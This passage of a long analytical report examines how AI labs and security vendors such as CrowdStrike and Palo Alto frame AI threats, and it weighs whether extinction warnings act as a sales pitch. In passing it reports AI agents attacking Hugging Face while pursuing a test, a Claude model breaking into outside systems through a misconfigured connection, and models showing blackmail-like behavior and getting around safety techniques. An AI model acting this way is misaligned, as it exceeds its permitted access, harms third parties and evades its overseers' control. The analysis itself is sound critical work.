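| No general release of new frontier models | Anthropic | In force until misuse filters improve |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research | Anthropic | Announced as an experiment |
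| Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | OpenAI | Proposed, with no agreed measure |
| Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Six companies | Due by 31 December |

OpenAI had also held back some training after the July attack. These are sacrifices, and nothing comparable happened in 2023. But every measure in the table is voluntary, so the companies can abandon any of them.

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, centered his criticism on this. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous and believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks Amodei's concern comes second to business. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

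Karpf's best argument concerns the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Entry-level jobs at Anthropic are advertised at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator who sits at the next desk, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one. Karpf expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

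METR's record so far fits half of Karpf's prediction. METR does not seem captured, since it told the public that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold when the company's own report said otherwise. It also took no payment for investigating OpenAI. But Karpf looks right that METR lacks power, because it can disagree in public but cannot make either company act. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

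In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) offers an alternative. He argues that if the law made AI companies pay when their products hack websites, and the authorities enforced it strictly, the companies would slow down to avoid "being fined out of existence". He does not expect them to ask for this. He says the regulations Anthropic supports would all give it an advantage by forcing competitors to adopt practices it already has.

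Amodei responds that he wants the government involved too. In September he called for a law requiring other frontier companies to accept evaluators, and in November he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. He argues that liability alone is not enough, and Mowshowitz agrees. Amodei's position on state laws has also become stricter. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with the June essay, proposed letting states regulate matters such as child safety but not the specific safety functions covered by a federal law. By November he wanted federal rules to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Karpf had predicted that Anthropic would revise its proposals when they got in its way, but this change was toward stricter regulation.

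The two men still differ over what should happen after an accident. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided by fault. In Anthropic's own break-ins, an outside partner had built the exercises, and a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet. Under Amodei's rule, Anthropic could argue that the partner deserved much of the blame. It could not make that argument if developers had to pay whenever their models broke into someone's systems, so it would have a stronger reason to check the connection itself.

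## How security companies present AI to customers and investors

Security companies already sell protection against AI attacks, so a worried business does not have to wait for a liability law or a slowdown. Two of the largest are CrowdStrike, whose Falcon software monitors laptops and servers for intruders, and Palo Alto Networks, which began by making firewalls. Both had early access to Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing and reported record business in the following months.

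Security companies need customers to believe that AI is dangerous enough to need guarding, but not so dangerous that they stop using it, because much of the companies' new business comes from monitoring customers' own AI agents.

### From threat to product

On CrowdStrike's earnings call of 3 June 2026, its chief executive, George Kurtz, called adopting AI "an existential imperative" and warned that attacks could threaten "enterprise survival". He used the threat to argue that companies urgently need to act, and offered CrowdStrike's products as the answer.

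The threat is the best-supported part of Kurtz's claim. Some firms do collapse after a cyberattack, as KNP Logistics did, and AI makes attacks cheaper. Kurtz also described the scale of the danger correctly, because "enterprise survival" can only mean a company's survival.

The urgency came from Mythos. In its results release the same day, CrowdStrike (2026) quoted Kurtz as saying that "the worlds of cybersecurity and frontier AI collided" that quarter, which he called "the Mythos moment". The urgency is partly justified, since attackers who find flaws faster leave defenders less time to install fixes. But companies still have to work out what to do, and a firm with a hundred unpatched servers might get more from hiring another administrator than from any new software.

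Kurtz used the word "existential" to describe the need to adopt AI, not the threat of being attacked. If a company that goes without AI will fail, it can't avoid the new dangers by staying away. But Kurtz also said on the call that adopting AI is "simply too risky without cybersecurity from the start", according to Cybersecurity Dive. By this reasoning, a company can survive only by adopting AI with security.

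The claim that companies already need AI to survive is the weakest part of the argument. Most respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey reported no profit from AI, yet their organizations were still in business. AI may become necessary for survival in some industries, as computers did in banking, but business results so far do not show that it already is.

Security companies then introduce their product. Kurtz described his company as "AI security infrastructure, critical to successful AI adoption". But a customer who accepts the earlier claims has learned only that it needs security, which it could get from a competitor or from better habits. Ireland's health service had security alerts in 2021 but lacked the people to follow them up.

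The next morning, CrowdStrike's shares were down more than 7%, and Palo Alto's were down more than 3%, two days after it reported its own results.

### The Mythos moment, quarter by quarter

By the next call, on 26 August, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to CrowdStrike's *Q2 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Kurtz introduced AI agents themselves as a second threat and the market's newest adversary. He spoke of agents that "go rogue" and of an "arms race", and said the Mythos moment had "turned into acceleration".

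Kurtz alternated between danger and revenue almost sentence by sentence, telling investors that AI was driving more attacks and then that it was driving more spending. Brian Essex, an analyst at JPMorgan, asked how long the strength that followed Mythos would last. Kurtz expected it to continue, partly because "we are only gonna see more stories around agents gone wild". This is a sensible answer on an earnings call, since investors want to know about future demand, and demand for protection depends on how frightened customers are.

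Security companies mostly report growth as annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of their active subscriptions. Net new ARR is the amount added to that total in a quarter, after cancellations. The table compares the three quarters of 2026 with the autumn quarter of 2025. Constellation Research's *CrowdStrike reports strong Q3, 22% revenue growth* gives the growth rates for the 2025 quarter. The latest figures come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) and Thoelcke's *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* (2026).

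| Quarter ended | Net new ARR | Change in net new ARR from a year earlier | Total ARR | Revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about $265 million | +73% | about $4.9 billion | 22% |
| April 2026 | $256 million | +32% | $5.51 billion | 26% |
| July 2026 | $333 million | +51% | $5.84 billion | 26% |
| October 2026 | $419 million | +58% | $6.26 billion | 28% |

The table's rows from April down support Kurtz's story, but the first row shows that net new ARR had already grown by 73% in the autumn of 2025, months before anyone outside Anthropic and its partners had heard of Mythos. A weak quarter a year earlier inflated that percentage. A faulty CrowdStrike update had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and the company added only about $153 million of ARR that autumn. Percentage changes in net new ARR swing a lot for reasons like this, so they are a poor way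 to measure the effect of a single event.

Total annual recurring revenue (ARR) is steadier, with growth rising from 24% in April to 27% in October. If growth had stayed at 24%, CrowdStrike would have ended October with about $6.1 billion in ARR, so the acceleration added roughly $150 million. The effect of Mythos could be larger than that if growth would otherwise have slowed, or smaller because ARR growth had been accelerating for five straight quarters, the first two of which ended before Anthropic announced the model. Even the quarter that Kurtz named after Mythos had only 23 days left at the time of the announcement.

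CrowdStrike had also introduced Falcon Flex, a sales plan in which customers commit to an overall sum and can then switch on whichever products they like. Customers who moved to Flex raised their ARR by more than 40% on average, and ARR from Flex accounts doubled in a year to $2.29 billion. Some customers probably moved because they already planned to spend more. Kurtz credited both AI and Flex in August, but CrowdStrike has published nothing that separates their effects.

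The call also shows how a general fear becomes a list of purchases. Gabriela Borges of Goldman Sachs asked what a large financial company should buy when it moves its agents from a sandbox to real customer data. Kurtz listed control over the agents' identities, data protection, monitoring of the agents as they run, a view of the company's weak points, and tracking of where the agents connect. CrowdStrike sells all of these. Its product for monitoring AI, then called AIDR, is priced separately and charged partly by the token, so a customer's bill can rise with its use of AI even if no one attacks. Kurtz thinks the product could outgrow the company's main business because each worker will have an estimated 90 agents.

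None of this makes the products useless. An agent with access to customer records does need limits, as Anthropic's own incidents showed.

### Two messages from Palo Alto

Nikesh Arora, who runs Palo Alto Networks, has been unusually frank about how advanced AI helps security companies commercially. In April he had staff run Mythos on the company's own systems. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Palo Alto Networks' Nikesh Arora is building a defense* that the model found weaknesses at a speed and scale that troubled him, and that he also realized such models had created "the best marketing moment for the cybersecurity industry in history". He said that before Mythos, a chief executive who got a call about security might as well have told him to stand next to the insurance salesman, but now chief executives wanted to talk.

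In June, Arora told investors that AI was making security a "mission-critical priority". In November he credited the company's results to customers who wanted protection against "an unprecedented threat environment". Nineteen days later, in a conference session called "The Dark Side of AI", he said people "shouldn't be scared at all" and that defenders were winning. *$375 billion CEO vouches for AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Arora spent most of the session laughing. He joked that the AI labs had stolen his role as the pessimist, and said that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had kept proving AI to be "so dangerous from a cyber perspective that business is great for us".

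Both messages can be true, since attacks can increase while defenses improve faster. Arora is optimistic because, he says, hackers usually want a trophy, want money, or want to shut something down for a government, and in two of those three cases things go back to normal. This is close to Bostrom's distinction between endurable and terminal harm, and it is a useful one for a security executive to make in public. But Arora is too optimistic about attacks for money. The gang that hit Ireland's hospitals wanted money, and recovery took months. He also leaves out attackers with other motives, such as the OpenAI agents that were trying to pass a test.

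However, he said he would be "cautious of letting agents have agency just yet", because they do not answer consistently enough to approve mortgages or insurance claims, and people cannot check the overnight work of 10,000 of them. He wants Palo Alto to train AI to supervise them. To do this, the company has agreed to pay $4.5 billion in stock for Applied Compute, a start-up that trains and runs open-weight models, which anyone can download. His reassuring message therefore also leads to a purchase. AI supervision may be the only kind that scales, but Anthropic's own monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

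### How much of the growth Palo Alto bought

Palo Alto's results look even better than CrowdStrike's. In the quarter to 31 October its revenue rose 39% to $3.44 billion, and ARR from what it calls next-generation security rose 66% to $9.73 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Palo Alto Networks Q1 FY27 revenue $3.44B (+39%), raises FY27 guide* (2026). But the company had recently bought the identity security firm CyberArk for $25 billion and Chronosphere, which monitors software systems, for $3.35 billion.

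An acquisition adds the acquired firm's subscriptions to the buyer's total all at once. For the next year, the annual growth rate is calculated from a current total that includes them and an earlier one that doesn't. After that, both totals include them, so the rate drops even if demand is unchanged.

Palo Alto's own forecast includes this drop. The company expects about $11.5 billion of next-generation ARR in July 2027, up about 26% from $9.1 billion in July 2026. In the most recent quarter, from July to October, ARR rose by about 7%, or roughly 30% at a yearly rate, with both acquisitions already in the total. On either basis, acquisitions account for about half of the 66% growth, or slightly more.

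Revenue for individual products supports the same conclusion. 金融界's *Palo Alto(PANW.US)Q4电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's September call, reports growth in the year to July of 17% in network and AI security, 25% in Cortex, its platform for security teams, and 21% in Idira, its identity platform. The Idira figure is pro forma, meaning it treats an acquired business as if the company had owned it all along. Weighted by size, the three grew by about 19%, while the company reported overall growth of 24% for the year and 34% for the final quarter.

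Growth of 19% is healthy for a business of that size, and there are signs of additional new demand. In September Palo Alto forecast revenue of $14.1 to $14.2 billion for the current fiscal year, and in November it raised the forecast to about $14.5 billion. That increase is better evidence of what customers did after Mythos than the 39% figure is.

CrowdStrike's ARR will soon need to be read with the same care. On 23 November it agreed to buy Zscaler, which secures connections between users, applications and the internet, for about $43.9 billion in stock. The companies expect to start with more than $10 billion of combined ARR, compared with the $6.26 billion CrowdStrike had alone. They expect the deal to close between August 2027 and January 2028. CrowdStrike's ARR will then jump because of the acquisition, so the increase won't be evidence that fear is bringing in new customers.

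### Words borrowed from the safety debate

Kurtz described CrowdStrike in a new way in the Zscaler announcement, saying it could become "the largest AI safety and security company the world has ever seen". AI safety there means controlling which files and websites a customer's agents can reach, whereas for METR or the Center for AI Safety it includes keeping a system far more capable than people from escaping human control.

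Security companies have adopted other terms from the debate about AI risk. On the analysts' call that day, Kurtz mentioned a "cyber superintelligence lab", where CrowdStrike builds its own security models, and promised "one kill switch" that would stop an agent on a device and cut off its path through the network. *5 Things To Know On CrowdStrike's 'Watershed' Zscaler Acquisition Deal* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Jay Chaudhry, Zscaler's chief executive, called agents "far more dangerous than humans" and then said that the combined platform would solve the problem.

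A switch like that would be useful. If an agent on an employee's laptop started sending salary records to an outside model, Falcon could spot it on the laptop while Zscaler followed the data. But the kill switch that people want in debates about extinction has to work on a system that nobody else can stop, and this one works only where the customer has installed it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's computers, so a CrowdStrike customer could not have switched them off.

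CrowdStrike makes a similar substitution in describing Project QuiltWorks, a coalition it launched in the spring with consultancies, resellers and other partners. In a June release, the company said the project's purpose was to "remediate frontier AI risk via the Falcon platform". Amodei listed four dangers of frontier models that same month, and Falcon can help with one of them, hacking. By August QuiltWorks had more than 25 partners and a pipeline of nearly $400 million in deals that sellers hoped to close. That figure counts the full value of contracts that may run for years, so it can't be compared directly with ARR.

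Journalists and consultants also blur the senses of "existential". Garfinkle writes of "an AI-driven doomsday scenario for humankind" and, in the next paragraph, calls AI an "existential challenge" for cybersecurity, an industry that is growing fast. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on security, calls AI-enabled cyber threats existential, by which it can only mean dangerous to its clients. Readers who have recently seen headlines about Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate may well think it means dangerous to humanity.

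This can work without anyone intending it. Each use of "existential" is correct, or at least arguable, but readers assume the threat is on the same scale as the last one they saw described that way.

Some people in the security industry distinguish threats to individual companies from much larger ones. In his CNBC interview of 2 December, Kurtz ranked rogue agents below a more ordinary danger, attack toolkits that let an unskilled criminal enter a company's name and have a fleet of agents carry out the attack. He presented this as a threat to companies. Insurers draw the distinction more strictly, because vague policy wording can cost them billions. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London market has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. An insurer can cover one company's losses with the premiums of a thousand others,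 but not when an attack cripples all of them in the same week.

### The labs supply the threat and the defense

Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public as too dangerous but supplied it to security companies. These decisions are consistent, just as mining companies can buy explosives that supermarkets can't sell. The arrangement also gives everyone involved something to advertise. Anthropic's caution draws attention to the model's power, and CrowdStrike promoted itself in a June release as the only security company to be a launch partner in both Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber.

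AI labs supply security vendors with models, but have begun to compete with them by selling their own models as cyber defenses. At least one frontier lab is also a CrowdStrike customer, and signed a deal in the summer worth eight figures a year.

An RBC analyst asked Kurtz about this competition in August, and he replied that CrowdStrike had fifteen years of data on real attacks that nobody else could get. Lee Klarich, Palo Alto's product chief, told Garfinkle he did not believe companies would trust the big AI labs with their security. His point about conflicts of interest is reasonable, but it also applies to Palo Alto, since security companies don't benefit when customers decide they have enough protection.

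Altman told Garfinkle that avoiding major security problems would take "a crazy amount of work" and that fixing every bug on the internet would be hard. OpenAI makes models that find these bugs and hopes to sell some of that security work.

### What the attack counts count

Vendors support their warnings with statistics, three of which circulated widely that autumn. The security vendor Check Point reported that organizations faced an average of 2,803 attacks a week in September, up 48% in a year. Kurtz said on CNBC that almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted, and that the number of vulnerabilities discovered had risen from 4,000 to 17,000 in a year.

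Check Point's figure comes to about 146,000 attacks a year on an average organization. If one in a thousand succeeded, that organization would be breached nearly three times a week. Almost all of these "attacks" must therefore be failed attempts, many of them automated and trivial, and a 48% rise in attempts doesn't mean 48% more harm.

The share of AI-assisted attacks depends on what counts as assistance. The term can cover both a criminal who asks a chatbot to fix the grammar of a phishing email and one whose AI agents find an unknown flaw and take over a network. More than half of American employees now use AI at work at least occasionally, so a share of nearly half is about what one would expect if criminals had taken it up like everyone else.

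The count of vulnerabilities is the most misleading of the three as a measure of danger. The flaws existed before anyone discovered them, and part of the fourfold rise came from Glasswing's partners looking for flaws to repair. The increase is a problem if repairs fall behind, and Kurtz told investors in August that they had.

Thoelcke notes that nobody has independently verified Kurtz's figures. He also reports that demand for incident response, the work of removing intruders and restoring systems, was so high that customers without a contract had to wait. A company has no obvious reason to invent delays that its customers would notice. CrowdStrike's gross margin on professional services also fell, from 24% to 16%.

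Palo Alto's research team, Unit 42, traced attacks on at least 19 organizations within two weeks to what it believes was one person or a small group, who had combined an open-source attack framework called Cairn with Chinese models that anyone can download. This is also vendor evidence, but it is more useful than a total because it names the tools and describes the method, so other researchers can look for the same traces. The attacks support the concern that Kurtz ranked above rogue agents, and Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos would not have prevented them.

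Executive surveys are weaker evidence than the evidence above. In BCG's survey from late 2025, about 60% of companies believed that attackers had used AI against them in the past year, while 7% had deployed AI-enabled defenses. Victims can rarely tell whether a person or a model wrote the email that fooled them, so the 60% figure largely measures suspicion. BCG also sells advice to companies that want to improve their defenses. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, produced with the consultancy Accenture, reports that 94% of respondents expected AI to be the biggest driver of change in cybersecurity and 87% called AI-related vulnerabilities the fastest-growing cyber risk. Both surveys are good measures of what leaders worried about before Mythos, but they provide little evidence of how often those worries came true.

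### Evidence from people who don't sell protection

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is a government agency that does not sell security products, and its forecasts support the general direction of the vendors' message. In May 2025 it judged that AI would almost certainly make intrusions more effective and efficient, making cyber threats more frequent and intense by 2027. It also thought that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. In July 2026, however, AI agents attacked Hugging Face with nobody directing them. The agents had a leading lab's unreleased model and a lot of computing power, so the NCSC may still have been right about ordinary criminals, but it underestimated the risk of a fully automated attack, and the vendors' warnings were closer to what happened.

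The agency also counts serious incidents, and it handled 204 "nationally significant" ones in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. This is a much better measure than 2,803 a week, because each incident was a real event that required a response. However, the rise came before Mythos, and attackers did not need advanced AI to do much of that year's damage. For example, the intruders who disrupted the retailer Marks & Spencer got in by impersonation.

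The British government's survey published in April 2025 found that 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year, mostly phishing. About 1% had suffered ransomware. The average cost of a business's most disruptive breach was around £1,600, which threatens the survival of very few companies.

Some attacks cost far more than the average. Marks & Spencer expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit from a cyberattack. Another attack stopped Jaguar Land Rover from making cars for about five weeks in 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a nonprofit that grades such events, put the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organizations. Both companies survived, but some of Jaguar Land Rover's small suppliers were in far more danger than the carmaker. A supplier with one large customer could not have bought software to protect itself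 from that customer's shutdown.

Insurers have a financial stake in whether AI is an existential threat to businesses, although some also sell security services. Coalition, an American insurer that sells them, reported that 60% of its claims in 2024 came from hijacked business email and fraudulent payments. Its average ransomware loss was about $292,000, which could ruin a small firm but would be a manageable loss for a large one. The broker Marsh found that cyber insurance prices kept falling through 2025. Competition between insurers explains part of the decline, but they are unlikely to have cut prices year after year if they expected many customers to go bankrupt.

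All of these figures come from before April 2026, so they can't show whether Kurtz was right to call the threats of that December the worst of his career, but they do provide a baseline for his claim. Before Mythos, serious attacks were becoming more common. A typical one cost little, and a rare one cost a fortune but usually didn't put the company out of business. A large rise in attacks would put many more firms in KNP's position. That would still be a danger to firms, and neither the vendors' figures nor the independent ones contain evidence about the survival of humanity.

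### Questions for a buyer

A company that hears AI described as an existential threat, and then hears about a product, could ask the seller:

- **Whose existence is at stake?** If the pitch mentions rogue superintelligence and the product scans laptops, the buyer should ask which of the two the price is based on.
- **What counts as an attack in that number?** Attempts, break-ins and losses are different things. A seller who has only attempts should be able to say how many got through.
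- **What did the AI do?** If the same attack would have worked without AI, an older and cheaper defense may stop it.
- **How many customers would this save, and out of how many?** If 1% of businesses suffer ransomware in a year, a product that halves the risk prevents one case for every 200 customers. Large companies and hospitals face higher odds, so for them the same product may be worth much more.
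- **What else would the money buy?** Backups that somebody has actually tried to restore, faster installation of fixes, and staff who read the alerts are dull purchases that would have helped in Ireland.
- **Who has tested it against a capable agent?** The simulated networks in which Mythos first succeeded had no defensive software. Running the same attack with the product switched on would show what it adds, provided that the vendor doesn't choose the test.
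- **How long would we wait for help?** In December 2026 a customer without a response contract had to join a queue.
- **What happens if your product is the thing that fails?** CrowdStrike still lists the update of July 2024 among the risks it describes to investors. That outage needed no attacker at all, and the more of a company's security that depends on one platform, the more one mistake can switch off.

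## Whether the warnings are a sales pitch

Security companies have a commercial reason to call AI dangerous because they sell protection from it. AI labs sell the AI itself, but critics accuse them of advertising it by warning that it could kill people. The accusation spread in September 2026 after Coxon resigned and Hubinger gave his 10% estimate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a public relations disaster or deliberate fear marketing.

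Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the best case that the warnings are a sales pitch. A professor of communication at Boston College, he argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. If AI can do that, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, adds that stories about rogue agents attract press coverage and impress investors, while the greater damage is what the companies themselves do to the environment. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that the pitch turns the risk into the moral reason to build AI, because conscientious people have to develop it before worse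 people do.

A frightening warning about AI can work as a sales pitch even to investors who take it seriously. Suppose an investor thinks a lab will be worth $5 trillion if AI can do most office work and $0.5 trillion if it can't, and puts the chance that it can at 20%. To that investor, the lab is worth $1.4 trillion. If the warning makes AI seem more powerful and the investor raises the chance to 40%, the value rises to $2.3 trillion. Subtracting a tenth for the chance that everybody dies still leaves about $2.1 trillion. A selfish investor might not subtract it, since selling the shares would not save anyone's life.

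### Where "criti-hype" comes from

Critics call this *criti-hype*. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in a blog post about technology criticism and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A promoter says an invention will transform society, a critic replies that it will ruin society, and both assume it works as advertised. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* discusses the post with him. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes a 2024 follow-up in which Vinsel scolds progressive academics for studying the latest hyped inventions when older technologies are already hurting people.

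Facebook is an earlier example. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* recalls the journalist Joseph Bernstein's argument that alarm about disinformation supported Facebook's sales pitch. If targeted posts had delivered Brexit and Donald Trump's 2016 victory, advertisers would have good reason to buy them. That alarm came from Facebook's opponents, whereas critics of the AI warnings say AI companies are promoting their own products by issuing them.

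Vinsel's definition describes an effect and doesn't require anyone to be lying. People who apply his term to the AI labs often mean more than that, and their charge contains at least four claims, each of which could be true without the others.

| Claim | What one would expect to see if it were true |
|---|---|
| The speakers don't believe the warnings | Warnings begin when there is something to sell, come only from people who profit, and cost them nothing |
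| The warnings help sales, whatever the intent | Buyers or investors respond to them, and companies use them in advertising |
| The warnings bring rules that favor large firms | Large labs support rules that rivals find harder to meet, and governments adopt them |
| The warnings distract from present harms | People who hear them worry less about present harms, or governments do less about them |

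### Do they believe it?

The warnings are much older than the products. The mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2008 paper on why AI systems would seek resources and try to preserve themselves. Altman and Musk warned about AI before they founded OpenAI, but this is weaker evidence that the warnings aren't a sales pitch. Seymour, drawing on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, points out that fear was part of the case for founding OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind. Fear could therefore attract money and researchers years before there was a chatbot to sell.

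People who had little to gain have given the same warnings. Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, and Coxon gave up shares that were two months from vesting. Someone who resigns may gain fame or a job with a campaign group, but these are worth much less than a stake in Anthropic.

Whistleblowers have also alleged that OpenAI's agreements with employees stopped staff from telling regulators about safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues cite the whistleblowers' 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. If the allegation is right, OpenAI did not treat its employees' warnings as advertising.

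Several of the harshest critics don't dispute that the warnings are sincere. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport complains of the labs' "ideological commitments to superintelligence" and calls their staff "far too weird" to act reasonably. The insult only makes sense if the staff mean what they say.

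Anthropic's training delay in November is also hard to explain as purely for show, because the company lost time against close competitors. But the sacrifice was small, and Anthropic made it after its shares had started trading.

A speaker can also be indifferent to the truth, rather than sincere or lying. Tech Policy Press' *Expanding hype literacy to protect democracy* argues that this is often the case with people who hype a product, and that investors push founders to tell the most ambitious story they can. Altman's record fits this description a little. He called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence in 2015, left extinction out of his best-known essay in 2024 and proposed limits on AI in 2026. But the evidence also changed a great deal over those years, and a sincere person would have responded to it.

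### What a prospectus can and can't confirm

Anthropic's prospectus is a useful check because investors can sue over it. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that sells shares with a materially misleading registration statement can owe investors damages even if it made an honest mistake.

That threat gives companies a reason to list every danger they can think of, so the line about existential risks is poor evidence that anyone at Anthropic is seriously worried about extinction.

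The statements of fact are better evidence. Anthropic told investors that its models had shown behavior resembling blackmail and had become better at getting around some safety techniques. If the critics are right that such stories raise the share price, making them up would be the kind of misstatement that the law punishes.

The prospectus is also less frightening than we would expect if the warnings were a sales pitch. Anthropic wrote it for investors, yet Mowshowitz complained that it barely mentions existential risk and is written to sound normal. The company's most alarming number came from an employee's post on X. Lawyers' caution probably explains the difference, but Anthropic does not seem to have thought that warning of extinction would attract investors.

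### Does fear sell?

It is harder to tell whether the warnings help sales, because nobody can observe what Anthropic's revenue would have been if its staff had kept quiet. Seymour's evidence, in the version of his essay titled *The extinction pitch* (2026), is that apocalyptic claims have not hurt the labs' valuations, and he gives a figure of $965 billion for Anthropic. But a company can grow despite frightening people, especially if its product is useful.

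Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, the year of the extinction statement. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the funding and the worry, which seems much more likely than the worry causing the funding. AI executives also talked mostly about opportunity in 2024 and 2025, when they were trying to raise the largest sums in the industry's history. If warning of extinction were their best sales pitch, they would have had good reason to keep using it then.

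Serazio studied more than seventy of AI companies' television commercials and reports themes including efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. The commercials promote using AI to organize a book club, write a child's fan letter or help with a eulogy. He thinks companies need such ads to make an unpopular technology feel authentic, while the warnings establish its power. That could be right, but his own evidence is that companies choose to sell convenience in their advertising.

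Smith (2026), an economics blogger, argues the opposite in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*. He imagines a salesman for the Cursed Microwave, which cooks perfectly but leaves its owners unable ever to work again and may do worse. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, similarly imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can't do anything about this while less cautious carmakers exist. The public seems unimpressed. In September, Axios described the labs as "in full panic" because they feared that people disliked AI and despised data centers.

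Ford's trucks are an imperfect comparison because catching fire only makes a truck worse, while the ability to find flaws in every major operating system makes a model more useful to anyone who needs flaws found. Warnings about what AI can do may therefore work as advertising, and the attention paid to Claude Mythos is a good example. Warnings that AI won't do as it's told, such as Anthropic's account of its models breaking into strangers' computers, are harder to explain as advertising because no bank wants an agent that ignores its limits.

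Seymour disagrees about the Hugging Face attack. He thinks OpenAI's models followed their instructions and that the company can't have been unhappy with the coverage. The coverage did advertise the models' hacking skills. But OpenAI had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face, and the attack led to a subpoena for the company and a pause in training.

Fear of AI probably helps the labs with some investors and recruits but hurts them with voters. An experiment could test whether the warnings also help sales by showing corporate buyers the same product with and without a warning about extinction. Until someone runs it, the claim is plausible but unproven. The best evidence for it comes from security vendors, who can sell frightened customers a product.

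### Rules that favor large firms

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode accuses the AI companies of wanting rules that permit their worst practices on surveillance, privacy and the environment and hinder smaller and foreign competitors.

Regulation can favor large AI developers because compliance often has a fixed cost. Suppose outside audits cost every developer $20 million a year. That would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its late-2026 rate, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in sales. To avoid this, Amodei proposes exempting developers that use less than a set amount of computing power. The exemption would protect most start-ups, but not a mid-sized lab trying to catch up with Anthropic.

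Other critics accuse the labs of wanting almost no rules. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* describes official lists of AI risks from before the warnings became common, including an American one from 2016 and a European one from 2021. None of them mentions the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement's wording in a speech. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that large AI companies had designed in the United States.

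A large company would benefit from either strict rules that drive out small competitors or voluntary rules that bind nobody. The record fits the voluntary version better. In 2023 Altman asked for licenses, which might have protected OpenAI from new rivals, but two years later he opposed requiring official approval. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because he worried about burdening the state's AI companies. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary.

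This does not show that the warnings caused the weak rules. Trump dislikes strict regulation and called the case for pacing a conspiracy, so fear of extinction can hardly explain his preference for voluntary commitments. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that tobacco and energy companies sought influence by playing down the dangers of their products. A company that wants to avoid regulation risks inviting it by telling legislators that its product could kill people.

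People can believe the warnings without trusting the labs. Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which Jacobin published eight days before Seymour's essay, treats the existential risks as real and concludes that managing them requires challenging the industry's concentrated power. That policy would be very bad for a company that was only pretending to be worried.

### Distraction from present harms

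In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* responds to that editorial. The linguist Emily Bender made a similar complaint to the BBC in 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her as summarizing the companies' message as "look over here", which she said diverts attention from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Ball (2026) also calls such fears a distraction in the title of his article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

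This is the best-tested of the four claims. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants from the first half of 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real stories, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In later studies, participants also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

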